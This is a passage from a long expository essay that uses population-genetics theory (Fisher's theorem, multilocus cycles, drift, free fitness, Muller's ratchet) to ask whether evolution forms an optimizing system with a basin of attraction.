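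Bialek finds a milder version of this in several other systems, including embryos and nerve circuits, where the parts can vary widely while performance stays close to the best possible. If evolving populations work this way, they could converge on a level of performance for an organ while their ways of building it drift apart. Researchers who looked only at the parts would then miss a basin in the space of performance.

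### High mean fitness

Mean fitness is the natural candidate if we picture populations climbing a landscape. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates two claims within this picture. One is that populations come to rest at, and only at, maxima of mean fitness. The other is that selection reliably increases mean fitness. Selection could increase mean fitness and still leave populations stuck short of a peak, or every peak could be a resting place that populations seldom reach. Both claims would have to hold for a population to be an optimizing system with high mean fitness as its target.

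Neither claim holds in general. Suppose that some members of a large population help the others. Everyone's fitness is 1 plus half the share of helpers, but helping lowers the helper's own fitness by 0.1. If everybody helps, everybody has a fitness of 1.4. But someone who doesn't help is always 0.1 better off than someone who does, so non-helpers spread until no helpers are left and everybody has a fitness of 1. This attractor has an enormous basin, since populations reach it from every mixture that contains non-helpers, yet mean fitness is lower there than in any other state.

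Mean fitness can fall even when no individual's fitness depends on what others do. Sex breaks up combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm the offspring that inherits it alongside different genes. Birch cites a 1964 model by the mathematician Patrick Moran in which selection on two genes lowers mean fitness and the population stops far from any fitness peak. *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* adds that even populations that climb do not usually take the steepest route, and that likening selection to goal-directed choice is therefore misleading.

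A more modest target is a state in which each organism does as well as it can, given what the others are doing. The population without helpers is in such a state, because nobody there would gain by helping. But a population with a stable mixture of genes may not be. In places with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant have some protection, while people with two copies are seriously ill. Selection keeps both variants in the population there, although some people do far worse than they would with one copy.

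The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before it reaches the end of the line. The sickle-cell mixture would be a temporary stop. It recovers when the frequencies of existing variants shift, but a new mutation that protected against malaria without causing disease could end it. Whether the mixture is an attractor therefore depends on whether new mutations count as perturbations. If they do, the population is in the final stop's basin of attraction, though it may remain at an earlier stop for a very long time.

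Birch suspects that searching for a universal law of maximization is a mistake. He suggests looking instead for principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that a particular trait evolved under those conditions. This approach also favours well-chosen traits over mean fitness as the target.

### A stable community of species

A community can lose its species while its mean fitness rises, so high mean fitness and a lasting community are separate targets. *Mathematical Model of Evolution of Non-Degenerate Replicator Systems* (2026) describes species that affect each other's growth rates. Most such models fix these effects, but this one lets them change slowly in whatever way raises mean fitness. Without constraints that keep every species in the system, the species disappear one after another. The rise in mean fitness is partly built into the model, so it isn't evidence that selection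 raises fitness in nature.

In 2020, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory proposed a target of the second kind, and a colleague posted the proposal in the comments on *The ground of optimization*. The configuration space is all arrangements of matter on a planet, the basin is all living arrangements, and the target set is the arrangements in which the types and numbers of living things stay roughly stable. The researcher argued that predators and prey evolve to be about evenly matched. If a predator became so good that it ate all its prey, it would die out too, and the remaining species would be in balance. The researcher thought the same reasoning probably covered changes in climate.

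The basin is too large, because a planet with one last dying animal is alive but will soon be lifeless. Excluding doomed planets would fix this. The target is the bigger problem, since "roughly stable" does not specify which species, how many of each, or for how long. A planet with a million species could qualify, and so could one with a single kind of microbe. If an asteroid turned the first planet into the second, the planet would still have reached its target. Predator and prey numbers can also cycle, so stability of any kind is not guaranteed.

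Along with the proposal, the researcher warned that living things can be in balance in many ways, like a ball on a surface with many valleys. In the researcher's view, life fell into a valley where intelligence happened to arise, and natural selection did not optimize for it. Life may not have reached the bottom of that valley yet, because humans may turn out to be the predator that destroys itself by succeeding.

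Robustness is easy to achieve if the target is all the valleys together, because a push from one valley into another still counts as success. If the target is a single valley, an ecologist could test the claim by listing the species and the normal range of their numbers, removing some animals or introducing others, and seeing whether the original numbers return.

Even if they did, natural selection might not be the reason. In the example of the too-successful predator, the community becomes stable by losing species, and no inherited trait has to change. Arthur describes a similar process, a "progressive sieve", in which gravel falls through finer and finer grids. Only the smallest stones reach the bottom, but no stone shrinks.

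### The survival of life

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint says that an optimizing system "dies" when something pushes it past the outer rim of its basin. On this account, an existential catastrophe is when "the optimizing system of life on Earth" crosses its rim. Flint does not specify this system's target set.

If the target is only that life exists, the system does not count as optimizing, for the same reason as the bottle cap. A planet with life may keep it, but a planet that has lost all its life does not regain it through natural selection, which needs something that already reproduces. The basin is therefore no larger than the target set. Life could begin again from chemistry, but that would be a different process with its own basin.

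A minimum number of organisms works better as a target. Ten bacteria in fresh broth soon become a million, and they do so again if someone kills all but ten. The target "at least a million bacteria" therefore has a basin of attraction larger than the target itself. But genetically identical bacteria would recover just as well, so the recovery shows the robustness of reproduction, not of natural selection.

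Arthur discusses Daisyworld, an imaginary planet where white daisies reflect sunlight and cool the planet, while black daisies absorb it and warm the planet. If the sun is fairly strong, a surplus of black daisies makes the planet hotter than is ideal for either colour, and white daisies spread until it cools. The temperature returns to a narrow range from many starting mixtures of daisies. This range is a proper target, and its basin of attraction has a boundary, because the planet can't cool itself once heat has killed every daisy.

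Without white daisies, black daisies keep warming the planet until the heat limits their own growth, so the temperature settles above the level at which they grow best. Arthur concludes that selection for persistence does not necessarily maximize reproduction. Life on a planet could therefore be likely to persist without its organisms being as numerous or as fit as they could be.

### Trends without a destination

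In 2023, McShea argued that most of the large-scale evolutionary trends biologists have proposed, such as the one toward larger bodies, would be goal-directed to some degree if they occurred. Only a few are well documented. Trends driven by selection qualify because they can be persistent and plastic, with ecological surroundings as the field. McShea does not think this makes any outcome inevitable, because something can be directed toward a goal and still fail to reach it.

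Saying that a lineage has a trend is a weaker claim than saying it has a basin around a small target set, since a trend needs only a direction. Suppose a group of birds starts near the smallest size at which a bird can live. Its descendants can become larger but hardly any smaller, so their average size rises even if large birds have no advantage. McShea counts this as goal-directed, because the disadvantages of being too small hold back every lineage that approaches the limit. But the birds' sizes spread out over time, whereas an attractor would draw them together.

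McShea does not count limits that are purely mathematical. An animal cannot have fewer than zero legs, but no physical field enforces this.

Goal-directedness in this sense does not require selection either. When the virus that causes COVID-19 mutates, the letter U replaces other letters in its genetic sequence, especially C, more often than expected by chance. The share of U therefore rises, presumably until selection against harmful changes stops it. McShea counts this as goal-directed too, with the chemistry of mutation as the field. This trend is also closer to Flint's definition than the trend in bird size, because the share of U has a definite level at which to settle.

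McShea describes three reactions to the conclusion that most trends would qualify as goal-directed, and admits to having each of them at times. One is to reject field theory because it treats the history of life as a more elaborate version of a ball in a bowl, and so misses whatever made people wonder about purpose in evolution. Another is to accept the theory and look for what is special about evolution in something other than goal-directedness. The third, which McShea usually prefers, is to give up the mystery and measure how persistent and plastic each trend is. This reaction is the most useful for the question of basins, because it requires finding lineages that have been pushed off course and recording whether they come back.

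## Theory of large populations: when selection leads to a stable state

When a population is so large that chance differences in who reproduces average out, selection changes gene frequencies by an exact rule. Mathematicians have proved that some of these rules always lead the population to a stable state. The best-known proof concerns a single gene whose effects on survival never change.

### One gene with fixed fitnesses

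Suppose that animals mate at random, that each generation dies before the next one breeds, and that a gene has two variants, A and B. Animals with two copies of A have a fitness of 0.9, those with one copy of each have 1, and those with two copies of B have 0.8. If A has frequency p, random mating produces the three types in the proportions p², 2p(1 − p) and (1 − p)². Mean fitness is therefore

w̄ = 0.9p² + 2p(1 − p) + 0.8(1 − p)² = 0.8 + 0.4p − 0.3p².

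If A has frequency p, a copy of A shares its animal with another A with probability p and with a B otherwise, so its average fitness is 1 − 0.1p. The average for a copy of B is 0.8 + 0.2p. These are equal when p is 2/3. A spreads when it is rarer than that and declines when it is more common, so its frequency approaches 2/3 from any start that includes both variants. If A starts at 1%, it takes about 30 generations to reach half. Close to 2/3, the gap shrinks by about 7% per generation.

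Mean fitness at 2/3 is 0.933, the highest value the formula allows. A population of only the mixed type would have a mean fitness of 1, but it could not last, because half the offspring of mixed parents have two identical copies.

It is no coincidence that the population comes to rest at the top of the curve. Bürger (2013), in *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics*, gives the change in p over one generation as

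Δp = p(1 − p)/(2w̄) × (slope of w̄),

where the slope is the rate at which mean fitness rises as p rises. The fraction is positive whenever both variants are present, so p moves in the direction in which mean fitness increases. When one variant is rare the fraction is tiny, and p hardly moves even on a steep slope.

A stronger result in Bürger's survey is that, for one gene with any number of variants, mean fitness never falls from one generation to the next and stays the same only at an equilibrium. A population moving toward a fitness peak therefore cannot overshoot it and end up with lower mean fitness than before. Mean fitness is then a Lyapunov function, so the population cannot cycle or behave chaotically. It always approaches a single equilibrium.

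The proof is short if births and deaths happen continuously. Write pᵢ for the frequency of variant i, mᵢ for the average growth rate of its copies, and m̄ for the mean growth rate of the population. Then m̄ changes at the rate

2 Σ pᵢ(mᵢ − m̄)².

Each term is a frequency times a square, so the sum cannot be negative. It is zero only when all the variants present do equally well.

A Lyapunov function guarantees that a population settles, but the state it settles into can depend on where it starts. The earlier example with two attractors had fitnesses of 1.1, 1 and 1.2, with the mixed type the least fit. Mean fitness in that example is 1.2 − 0.4p + 0.3p², which is lowest at p = 2/3, the boundary between the basins, and rises on both sides. Mean fitness therefore rises continually even in populations that end at all A, the lower of the two peaks.

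By contrast, if a stable mixture contains every variant of the gene, it attracts every population in which all the variants are present. This is the best case for calling a population under selection an optimizing system, since the target is a single point and the basin is nearly the whole space. But the proof assumes that mating is random, selection acts through survival, each genotype's fitness is fixed, and there is no mutation or migration.

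### What Fisher's theorem adds

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher argued that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, a result he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and Fisher counted only the part that comes from adding up the separate effects of gene variants. In the one-gene model with continuous births and deaths, this variance is exactly the sum above, so fitness increases faster when the variants differ more in fitness.

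For decades, most geneticists thought Fisher's fundamental theorem described the total change in mean fitness, and concluded that it held only under special conditions. Price (1972) argued in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* that Fisher meant only the part due to natural selection. Fisher treated everything else as a change in the environment, including crowding, climate, other species and even the way one gene's effect depends on another. On this reading, selection always makes a species fitter for the conditions of a moment ago. But those conditions keep changing, partly because of selection itself, and Price thought mean fitness was about as likely to fall as to rise.

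Baez (2021) shows in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that, for types that make copies of themselves, the rate of change of mean fitness equals the variance in fitness plus the average rate at which the types' fitnesses are changing.

In the earlier example of helpers, the second term outweighs the first. Everyone's fitness, read here as a growth rate, is 1 plus half the share of helpers, minus a cost of 0.1 for those who help. When half the population helps, the variance in fitness is 0.0025, so selection raises mean fitness at that rate by favouring those who avoid the cost. But selection also reduces the share of helpers at a rate of 0.025, which lowers everyone's fitness at half that rate, 0.0125. This loss is five times the gain, so mean fitness changes at a rate of 0.0025 − 0.0125 = −0.01.

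If fitnesses are fixed, the second term is zero and mean fitness cannot fall. Otherwise, the theorem covers only part of the change in mean fitness. Grafen's *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* derives a formula for the total change, which also has to account for a deteriorating environment, population density and new mutations.

Baez shows that, with a suitable measure of distance between populations, the variance in fitness equals the square of the speed at which a population's composition changes. This holds even when fitnesses change. Differences in fitness therefore always produce change, though not necessarily progress. Baez also notes that a very wide class of equations fits this framework if we call each quantity's growth rate its fitness. Some of those equations describe systems that cycle forever, so Fisher's theorem does not by itself imply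 that a population reaches a stable state.

### Several genes and recombination

When organisms mate, recombination shuffles the parents' genes into new combinations. Suppose that each organism carries one copy of each of two genes, as some algae do. The first gene has variants A and a, and the second has variants B and b. The combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 1, while the mismatched combinations Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.5.

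If half the population is AB and half is ab, mean fitness is 1, and half of all matings are between unlike partners. If the genes lie on different chromosomes, half the offspring of those matings are mismatched, so a quarter of the next generation is mismatched and its mean fitness is 0.875. Mean fitness keeps falling toward 0.82 as long as the variants stay exactly balanced, but this balance is unstable. If A and B are both slightly more common than a and b, AB eventually takes over and mean fitness returns to 1.

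Each variant's frequency was 50% both before and after the first round of mating, but mean fitness had dropped. Gene frequencies alone therefore do not determine mean fitness, so a landscape drawn over them is incomplete. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, credits Moran's 1964 paper with this result and the two mentioned earlier, that mean fitness can fall and that populations can stop away from its peaks.

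A population can still reach a stable state when mean fitness does not predict which state that will be. *Bistability in two-locus models with selection, mutation, and recombination* (2010) describes a model in which some populations have two stable states, one with higher mean fitness than the other. More recombination lowers the higher mean fitness and raises the lower one.

But some populations never settle into a stable state. Around 1980 the mathematician Ethan Akin and the ecologist Alan Hastings showed that variant frequencies at two genes with two variants each can cycle indefinitely, even when every genotype's fitness is fixed. These are stable limit cycles, so populations with similar frequencies are drawn into the same cycle. According to Bürger, they arise when selection and recombination are of similar strength. Selection then builds up favourable combinations of variants about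 as fast as recombination breaks them apart.

Cycles disappear when selection is weak enough. Without selection, recombination removes a fixed fraction of any association between two genes in each generation. For genes on different chromosomes the fraction is a half, so less than 0.1% of an association remains after ten generations. For close neighbours that recombine 1% of the time, about 90% remains after the same period. If selection is weak compared with recombination, combinations of genes are therefore close to random, and mean fitness rises almost as if each gene evolved on its own.

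In *Convergence of multilocus systems under weak epistasis or weak selection*, Nagylaki, Hofbauer and Brunovský (1999) proved that populations under weak selection approach an equilibrium, apart from certain exceptional cases, for any number of genes and variants. The same holds if selection is strong but epistasis is weak. Epistasis means that the effect of one gene depends on which variants of other genes are present. Without epistasis, mean fitness is a Lyapunov function. These theorems apply to much plausible evolution, since many traits depend on numerous genes with small effects. However, they do not give a general threshold for how weak selection or epistasis must be.

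Selection does not always lead to a stable state, even when variants at different places in the genome are combined almost at random. Russell, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Stable cycling in quasi-linkage equilibrium*, modelled a gene that makes a protein and a stretch of DNA that the protein recognizes and cuts. In one run, a protein variant started at a frequency of 25% and its matching target at 75%, and both frequencies swung by smaller and smaller amounts until they reached 50%. In another run with the same parameters, they started at 5% and 95% and each kept swinging between near extinction and near fixation, so the steady state and the cycle had separate basins of attraction.

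The result also depended on how the model treated time. With separate generations, where parents die before their offspring breed, the large cycle attracted nearby populations. When Russell and colleagues made time continuous, the cycle repelled them, and in simulations every population that contained all the variants went to the steady state. The basins of attraction in such a model may therefore depend on whether generations overlap.

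Mutation can also affect whether a population reaches a stable state. In *Selection-recombination-mutation dynamics*, Chakraborty and Chakraborty (2023) studied two genes under weak selection and weak mutation. The population behaves as though it were climbing a landscape if mutations in the two genes happen independently, but it can enter a stable cycle if they tend to occur together.

Even with one gene, a population may not settle if selection acts on fertility. The number of offspring may then depend on which parents pair, so the one-gene proof doesn't apply, because it needs a single survival value for each genotype. Doebeli and Dejong (1998), in *A Simple Genetic Model with Nonequilibrium Dynamics*, found that such a population can alternate between two states each generation and return to this alternation after a small disturbance. Most simple genetic models do settle, according to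 *Stable Long Period Cycling and Complex Dynamics in a Single Locus* (2008). When they cycle, it is usually because fitness depends on how common each type is.

### Fitness that depends on the other types

Male side-blotched lizards in the western United States have orange, blue or yellow throats, and males of each colour get mates in a different way. Orange males are aggressive and take territory from blue males. Yellow males look like females and slip into the large territories of orange males to mate. Blue males guard their mates closely and keep yellow males away. Orange therefore does well when blue is common, yellow when orange is common, and blue when yellow is common. In the wild, the most common colour changes from orange to yellow to blue and back to orange over several years.

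A simple continuous-time model can show what such a cycle implies for a basin. Each colour's growth rate rises by a constant a times the share of the colour it beats, and falls by a constant b times the share of the colour that beats it. If a equals b, the product of the three shares never changes. For example, a population with 50% orange, 30% blue and 20% yellow has a product of 0.03, and it cycles forever through states with that same product. Its mean fitness stays constant.

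If a disease or a collector then changes the shares to 60%, 20% and 20%, the product drops to 0.024. The population moves to a wider loop and stays on it rather than returning to the old one. This kind of cycle is called neutral, and it is not an attractor.

If winning adds more than losing takes away (a > b), the product keeps rising until each colour has a third of the population. The product is then a Lyapunov function, and the basin contains every population that has all three colours. The shares spiral inward, though mean fitness may rise and fall on the way. If b is larger than a, the shares spiral outward, and each colour in turn comes close to dying out. In a finite population, one colour would soon be lost.

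Other kinds of dependence on frequency lead to chaos, in which tiny differences between starting points grow until prediction becomes impossible. In a contrived example with one copy of each gene, variant A has fitness 4(1 − p), where p is its frequency, and the other variant has fitness (1 − 2p)²/(1 − p). Mean fitness is always 1, and the next generation's frequency of A is 4p(1 − p). If A starts at 30%, its frequency after eight generations is 45%, but if it starts at 30.1%, the result is 72%.

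From almost any starting frequency, this population moves over the whole range from 0 to 1, so it has no small set of frequencies to reach. Some other chaotic systems stay within a small region and return to it when disturbed, and that region could be a target even though the path inside it is unpredictable. *Chaos and evolution*, a 1995 review, points out that populations that cycle or behave chaotically do not maximize any fitness function.

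### Whether an optimizer needs a fixed objective

Cycles like the lizards' are also the basis of an argument that evolution is not an optimizer. In physics, a field of forces is conservative if it follows the slopes of a single landscape, as it does for the ball in the two valleys. The forces on a ball in a circular river at a water park are not conservative, because pumps keep the water moving and the ball goes round forever, a path that no map of heights can explain. According to the argument, if a population can lose a trait, evolve it again and lose it again, then evolution is not conservative either. What counts as an improvement depends on the population's present state, so there is nothing fixed for evolution to optimize toward.

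One reply is that the same reasoning would disqualify some obvious cases of optimization. A program can learn chess by playing against itself. Its opponent changes as it learns, so the best way to play changes too, and the training could in principle cycle through the same strategies. Yet it would be odd to deny that this training is optimization. A defender of the argument could answer that the rules for checkmate are written into the program, whereas no definition of fitness is written in nature. That difference matters under definitions that require an explicit objective, but not under Flint's, which concerns only how a system behaves.

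Another reply is that evolution can optimize locally even if it does not optimize globally. When the environment changes slowly, each generation varies in many small ways, and selection shifts the population toward the fitter variants. Species that have changed little for a very long time, such as horseshoe crabs, may be at local fitness peaks. This reply fits the one-gene proof well, but a long period without change does not show that a species would return to its old form if disturbed.

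The argument's condition is also too strict, because selection can lead to a stable state without being conservative in the ordinary sense. Suppose three strains of bacteria have fixed growth rates of 1, 2 and 3. The pushes of selection do not cancel out around a closed loop in the space of the strains' shares, but the fastest strain still takes over from every mixture that includes it, and mean fitness rises throughout. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) explains that this kind of selection follows the slope of mean fitness if we measure distance differently, so that a rise from 1% to 2% counts as a longer step than a rise from 50% to 51%. Whether selection follows a slope can therefore depend on how we measure distance, even though the population ends up in the same state.

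The inward spiral in the lizard model is a clearer case, because a population can reach an attractor without following any slope of mean fitness. *Landscape construction in non-gradient dynamics* (2013) constructs a landscape even for a two-gene model in which populations do not simply move up or down a slope.

A population that never reaches a fixed state can also meet Flint's definition. The state of the two-gene model is a point in a three-dimensional space, and a stable limit cycle is a thin loop in that space. If a disturbance moves the population off the loop, the population returns to it, though perhaps ahead of or behind where it would have been. The loop as a whole, rather than any single point on it, is therefore a small target with a larger basin.

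The argument does rule out, for a cycling population, the alternative definition in which a system optimizes by moving steadily up a ranking of states, because a population that returns to an earlier state cannot have moved up any ranking the whole time. Under Flint's definition, whether a cycling population counts as optimizing depends on whether its cycle attracts nearby states. Watching the lizards undisturbed would not show this, because neutral and stable cycles can look alike. A biologist would have to change the share of one colour and see whether the population returned to its old cycle or stayed on a new one.

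## Theory of finite populations: what genetic drift does to a basin

The proofs for large populations leave out chance, which continually shifts gene frequencies in a small population. Take the earlier gene with fitnesses of 0.9, 1 and 0.8, where selection brings variant A to two thirds. A herd of 50 animals carries 100 copies of the gene. After one generation, the frequency of A typically misses its expected value by about 5 percentage points, because chance affects which animals breed. Selection removes only 7% of a deviation per generation, so deviations accumulate, and the frequency is typically about 13 points away from two thirds. In a herd of 50,000, the typical distance is 0.4 points.

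Without mutation, drift eventually eliminates one variant permanently. Mutation reintroduces lost variants, so the population never settles in one state. We can describe such a population by the share of time it spends in each state in the long run, which is called its stationary distribution. If a thousand herds evolved separately for long enough, the same distribution would describe the share of herds in each state at any given moment.

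The stationary distribution usually doesn't depend on where the population started. Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, explain why for populations that move from one genotype to another. If there is some chance of getting from any genotype to any other, only one long-run distribution exists, and the probabilities approach it from every start. This distribution is then the only attractor in the space of probabilities, and its basin is the whole space. But it may be spread over so many genotypes that there is hardly a target, and a population may take an extremely long time to approach it.

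### Population size as an exponent

*The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Sella and Hirsh, 2005) derives the stationary distribution for populations in which mutations are so rare that each one either dies out or spreads to the whole population before the next appears.

Suppose that each individual carries one copy of a gene, that genotype B is 1% fitter than genotype A, and that mutation turns A into B as often as B into A. In the standard Wright-Fisher model, a new generation of N individuals replaces the old one all at once. If N is 10, a lone B among A's takes over 10.9% of the time and a lone A among B's 9.1%, compared with 10% for a mutant with no effect on fitness. If N is 1,000, the chances are about 2% for B and 5 in 100 billion for A.

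In the long run, the population must switch from A to B as often as from B to A. It leaves B less readily, so it has to spend more time there to make up for this. The result is

time at B / time at A = (fitness of B / fitness of A)^ν,

where ν is about 2(N − 1). For a 1% advantage, the ratio is 1.2 at N = 10, about 7 at N = 100, and 4 × 10⁸ at N = 1,000. The population of 10 has the better genotype 54% of the time, barely more than a coin toss would give it. The population of 1,000 almost never has the worse one.

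The exponent ν depends on how the model treats reproduction. Manhart and colleagues show that ν is exactly N − 1 in the Moran model, where one individual at a time dies and is replaced by a copy of another. Genetic drift is about twice as strong in that model as in the Wright-Fisher model, where ν is approximately 2(N − 1). They calculate that this approximation stays within 5% of the true exponent even if one genotype is ten times as fit as the other.

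Sella and Hirsh concluded from the balance between the two directions that harmful changes spread through a population in this steady state as often as helpful ones do. This contradicts a basic tenet of the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution. Both kinds of change are rare in a large population, while a small one repeatedly loses fitness and regains it.

Mutation is rarely symmetric, so we have to multiply each genotype's weight by the share of time the population would spend there under mutation alone, as *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* does for proteins. If mutation turned B into A ten times as often as A into B, the population of 10 would spend about eight times as long at A, the worse genotype, as at B. The population of 1,000 would still nearly always be at B.

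### When many poor genotypes outweigh one good one

Even with symmetric mutation, the fittest genotype can be rare. For example, a stretch of DNA 20 letters long might have one right letter at each position, with each right letter multiplying fitness by 1.01. There are about a trillion possible sequences, and only one has all 20 letters right. That sequence is the landscape's single peak, and every other sequence has at least one mutation that would raise its fitness.

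At N = 100, the right letter at each position is about 7 times as likely as each of the three wrong ones, so each position is right 71% of the time. The population has about 14 right letters on average, and all 20 less than 0.1% of the time. The perfect sequence is still the most probable one, about 136,000 times as probable as any particular sequence with 14 right letters. But there are 28 million sequences with exactly 14 right letters, so the population is about 200 times as likely to have one of them as the perfect sequence. At N = 10, the average is 5.7 right letters, only slightly more than the 5 expected from random letters. At N = 1,000, the sequence is perfect almost all the time.

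Selection therefore doesn't maximize fitness here, but the population does maximize something else. In 1988 the biologist Yoh Iwasa called it free fitness, by analogy with free energy in physics. For a group of n genotypes that all have fitness f, it is

free fitness = ln f + (ln n)/ν,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first term rewards fitness and the second rewards numbers, and the second shrinks as the population grows. At N = 100, sequences with 5, 14 and 20 right letters have free fitnesses of 0.182, 0.226 and 0.199. The group with 14 has the highest value of all.

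Free fitness can also be defined for a whole probability distribution, as the average of ln f plus a measure of how widely the distribution is spread. This quantity never falls as the probabilities change, so it is a Lyapunov function. But it describes the distribution, not any one population, and an individual population can lose fitness at any time, even while the free fitness of the distribution is rising.

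*Mount Fuji's stubby peak* (2026) varies the exponent in landscapes where every position contributes to fitness separately. When the exponent is zero, all sequences are equally likely and fitness is near the landscape's average. As the exponent grows, the distribution concentrates around the peak. The exponent acts like an inverse temperature in physics, so a small population corresponds to a high temperature.

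*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* (2022) argues against fully equating population size with inverse temperature, because one can stand in for the other only in a fixed environment. It also compares Sella and Hirsh's model to the theory of an ideal gas, since both leave out interactions. This comparison is less convincing, because the formula still holds when Manhart and colleagues allow the letters within a stretch of DNA to affect each other in any way. The model does, however, leave out competition between mutations that spread at the same time.

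### An average trait with a pull toward an optimum

Most traits depend on many genes, and biologists often know the best trait value without knowing any of the genes. Lande (1976), in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, modelled such a trait directly. Write z for the distance of the population's average from the optimum, σ for the typical spread among individuals, and w for the width of the fitness peak. The heritability h² measures how strongly offspring resemble their parents. In each generation

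next z = z − [h²σ²/(w² + σ²)] × z + chance,

where the chance term averages zero and has a variance of h²σ²/N. Selection removes a fixed fraction of the gap, and drift adds a random step. This is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which physicists used in 1930 to describe a particle that molecules jostle. The ball in a valley would behave like this under a constant rain of tiny shoves.

In the long run, z follows a bell curve centred on the optimum, with a variance of

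(w² + σ²)/2N.

Heritability has dropped out. A more heritable trait returns to the optimum faster, but it also drifts faster, and the two effects cancel.

For example, suppose that the best wing length for a bird is 80 mm, that individuals typically differ from their population's average by 2 mm, and that w is 20 mm. A bird whose wings are 2 mm off the optimum loses only 0.5% of its fitness. With a heritability of 0.2, selection closes about 0.2% of the gap per generation. A population that starts with an average of 70 mm is expected to average 75 mm after about 350 generations and 77.5 mm after 700, whatever its size. Once it reaches the optimum, its average will fluctuate around it, typically by about 2 mm with 50 breeding birds and 0.2 mm with 5,000.

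In Lande's model, drift makes the population fluctuate around the optimum, but it doesn't narrow the basin or slow the approach. Lande assumes, though, that heritable variation stays roughly constant. A small population tends to lose some of that variation, which would slow its return to the optimum.

### Traits without a pull

If wing length makes no difference to fitness, nothing brings the average back after it drifts. The variance of the average then grows in proportion to time, reaching h²σ²t/N after t generations. A population of fifty birds with the same heritability would typically drift 2 mm in 250 generations and 20 mm in 25,000. If a few long-winged migrants shifted the average, it would keep drifting from its new position. Like the satellite, such a trait has no attractor, though in reality it would eventually reach the limits on how long or short a wing can be.

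Drift and selection are hard to tell apart from how far a trait has moved. Lande examined horse fossils, including the step from *Mesohippus* to *Merychippus*. Over those roughly 15 million years, the height of one part of a molar rose by 26 times the typical spread within a species. Selection could have caused this by killing about two horses per million in each generation because of their teeth. Yet drift alone would have had a 5% chance of producing a change that large in a population of roughly 10,000 breeding animals.

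The direction of change was more informative. Teeth became taller relative to their length in almost all lines of horses, and Lande took this as evidence that selection was at least involved.

### The drift barrier

A trait can be under selection and still behave as if it were neutral near its best value. An enzyme that works twice as fast may be a great improvement when the enzyme is slow, but hardly matter when it is already fast. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (2018) models this with a fitness of

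1 − α e^(−βz),

where z is the quality of the trait and α and β are constants. Fitness always rises with z, so a purely uphill process would improve the trait forever. In a finite population, improvement stops where mutation and drift undo it as fast as selection produces it. Biologists call this limit the drift barrier.

We can roughly estimate its position by assuming that α is 0.1, β is 1, and each improvement raises z by one. Drift starts to outweigh selection when an improvement raises fitness by less than about 1/N, which happens at a z of about 4 for a population of 1,000 and about 11 for a population of a million. Fitness at these points is 0.16% and 0.00016% below its maximum.

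The population can converge on such a level from above or below, so it can serve as a target. But it isn't the best value of the trait, and it moves when population size changes. If a population of a million shrank to a thousand and stayed there, its enzymes would slowly get worse until they reached the new barrier.

### Muller's ratchet and the balance that stops it

The formula with the exponent ν holds only if mutations spread through the population one at a time. For a stretch of 20 letters in a population of 1,000, Manhart and colleagues' condition is a mutation rate below about 7 per million letters per generation, which is easy to meet. For a million letters in a population of ten million, the rate would have to be far lower than in any known organism. At actual mutation rates, many mutations would spread through such a population at once, and without sex, those in the same genome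 would be inherited together.

Muller's ratchet is one consequence of drift. Suppose an asexual population has 100,000 members, each offspring gets an average of 0.08 new harmful mutations, and each mutation reduces fitness by 1%. In an infinite population, mutation and selection would balance with about one individual in 3,000 free of harmful mutations. In this population, that is about 34 individuals, and sooner or later they will all, by chance, die without leaving mutation-free offspring. The best remaining individuals carry one harmful mutation, and they too will disappear in time, with each such loss counting as one click of the ratchet. Sexual organisms can escape by combining the undamaged parts of two genomes.

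Goyal, Balick and colleagues (2011), in *Rare beneficial mutations can halt Muller's ratchet*, argue that this decline in fitness usually leads an asexual population to an attractor short of extinction, because the supply of beneficial mutations grows as a genome deteriorates. The more damaged a genome is, the more chances there are for a mutation to repair the damage or compensate for it.

Let ε be the share of mutations that are helpful. At some critical value of ε, helpful mutations accumulate just fast enough to offset the ratchet. A population in poor condition has an ε above this value, so it improves, and ε falls toward the critical value as fewer helpful mutations remain available. A population in unusually good condition has an ε below it, so it declines until ε rises to the same value. In the population of 100,000, the critical value is only 2% if helpful and harmful mutations have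 effects of the same size.

Suppose a genome has 1,000 positions, each right or wrong, and every mutation flips one at random. The share of helpful mutations is then the share of wrong positions, so the balance lies at 20 wrong positions. A population with 5 wrong positions gets worse, while one with 100 gets better. About 3 × 10⁴¹ genomes have exactly 20 wrong positions, out of about 10³⁰¹ genomes altogether, so the target is still a tiny part of the space. The population keeps repairing some positions while others break, so its fitness fluctuates around the balance and it doesn't settle on any one of these genomes.

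Goyal and colleagues find such a balance for every population size and mutation rate. When mutation is very frequent compared with the strength of selection, however, the balance requires nearly half of all mutations to be beneficial, so the genome is barely adapted. Falling fitness can also shrink the population, which makes fitness fall faster, a process called mutational meltdown. They argue that the balance can survive a fairly strong effect of this kind because it depends only weakly on population size. Their account fits experiments in which small virus populations levelled off at lower fitness.

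Melissa and Desai (2024), in *A dynamical limit to evolutionary adaptation*, drop the assumption that helpful and harmful mutations have equal effects. They calculate the state in which fitness neither rises nor falls on average, and find that it can lie far from any peak. Moderately harmful mutations do the most damage, because very mild ones barely reduce fitness and severe ones hardly ever spread.

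Whether the balance is an attractor depends on how the effects of mutations change as fitness rises. If helpful mutations become rarer or weaker in fitter populations, as many experiments suggest, populations often move toward the balance, but Melissa and Desai show that they don't always. Goyal's attractor is therefore well supported for a simple class of models but doesn't hold in general.

### Drift from one basin to another

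In the earlier example with fitnesses of 1.1 for AA, 1 for the mixed type and 1.2 for BB, an infinite population that started near all A stayed there, though all B would have been fitter. A finite population can escape if mutation occasionally produces a B, because drift may then carry the frequency of B past the boundary, after which selection moves the population to all B.

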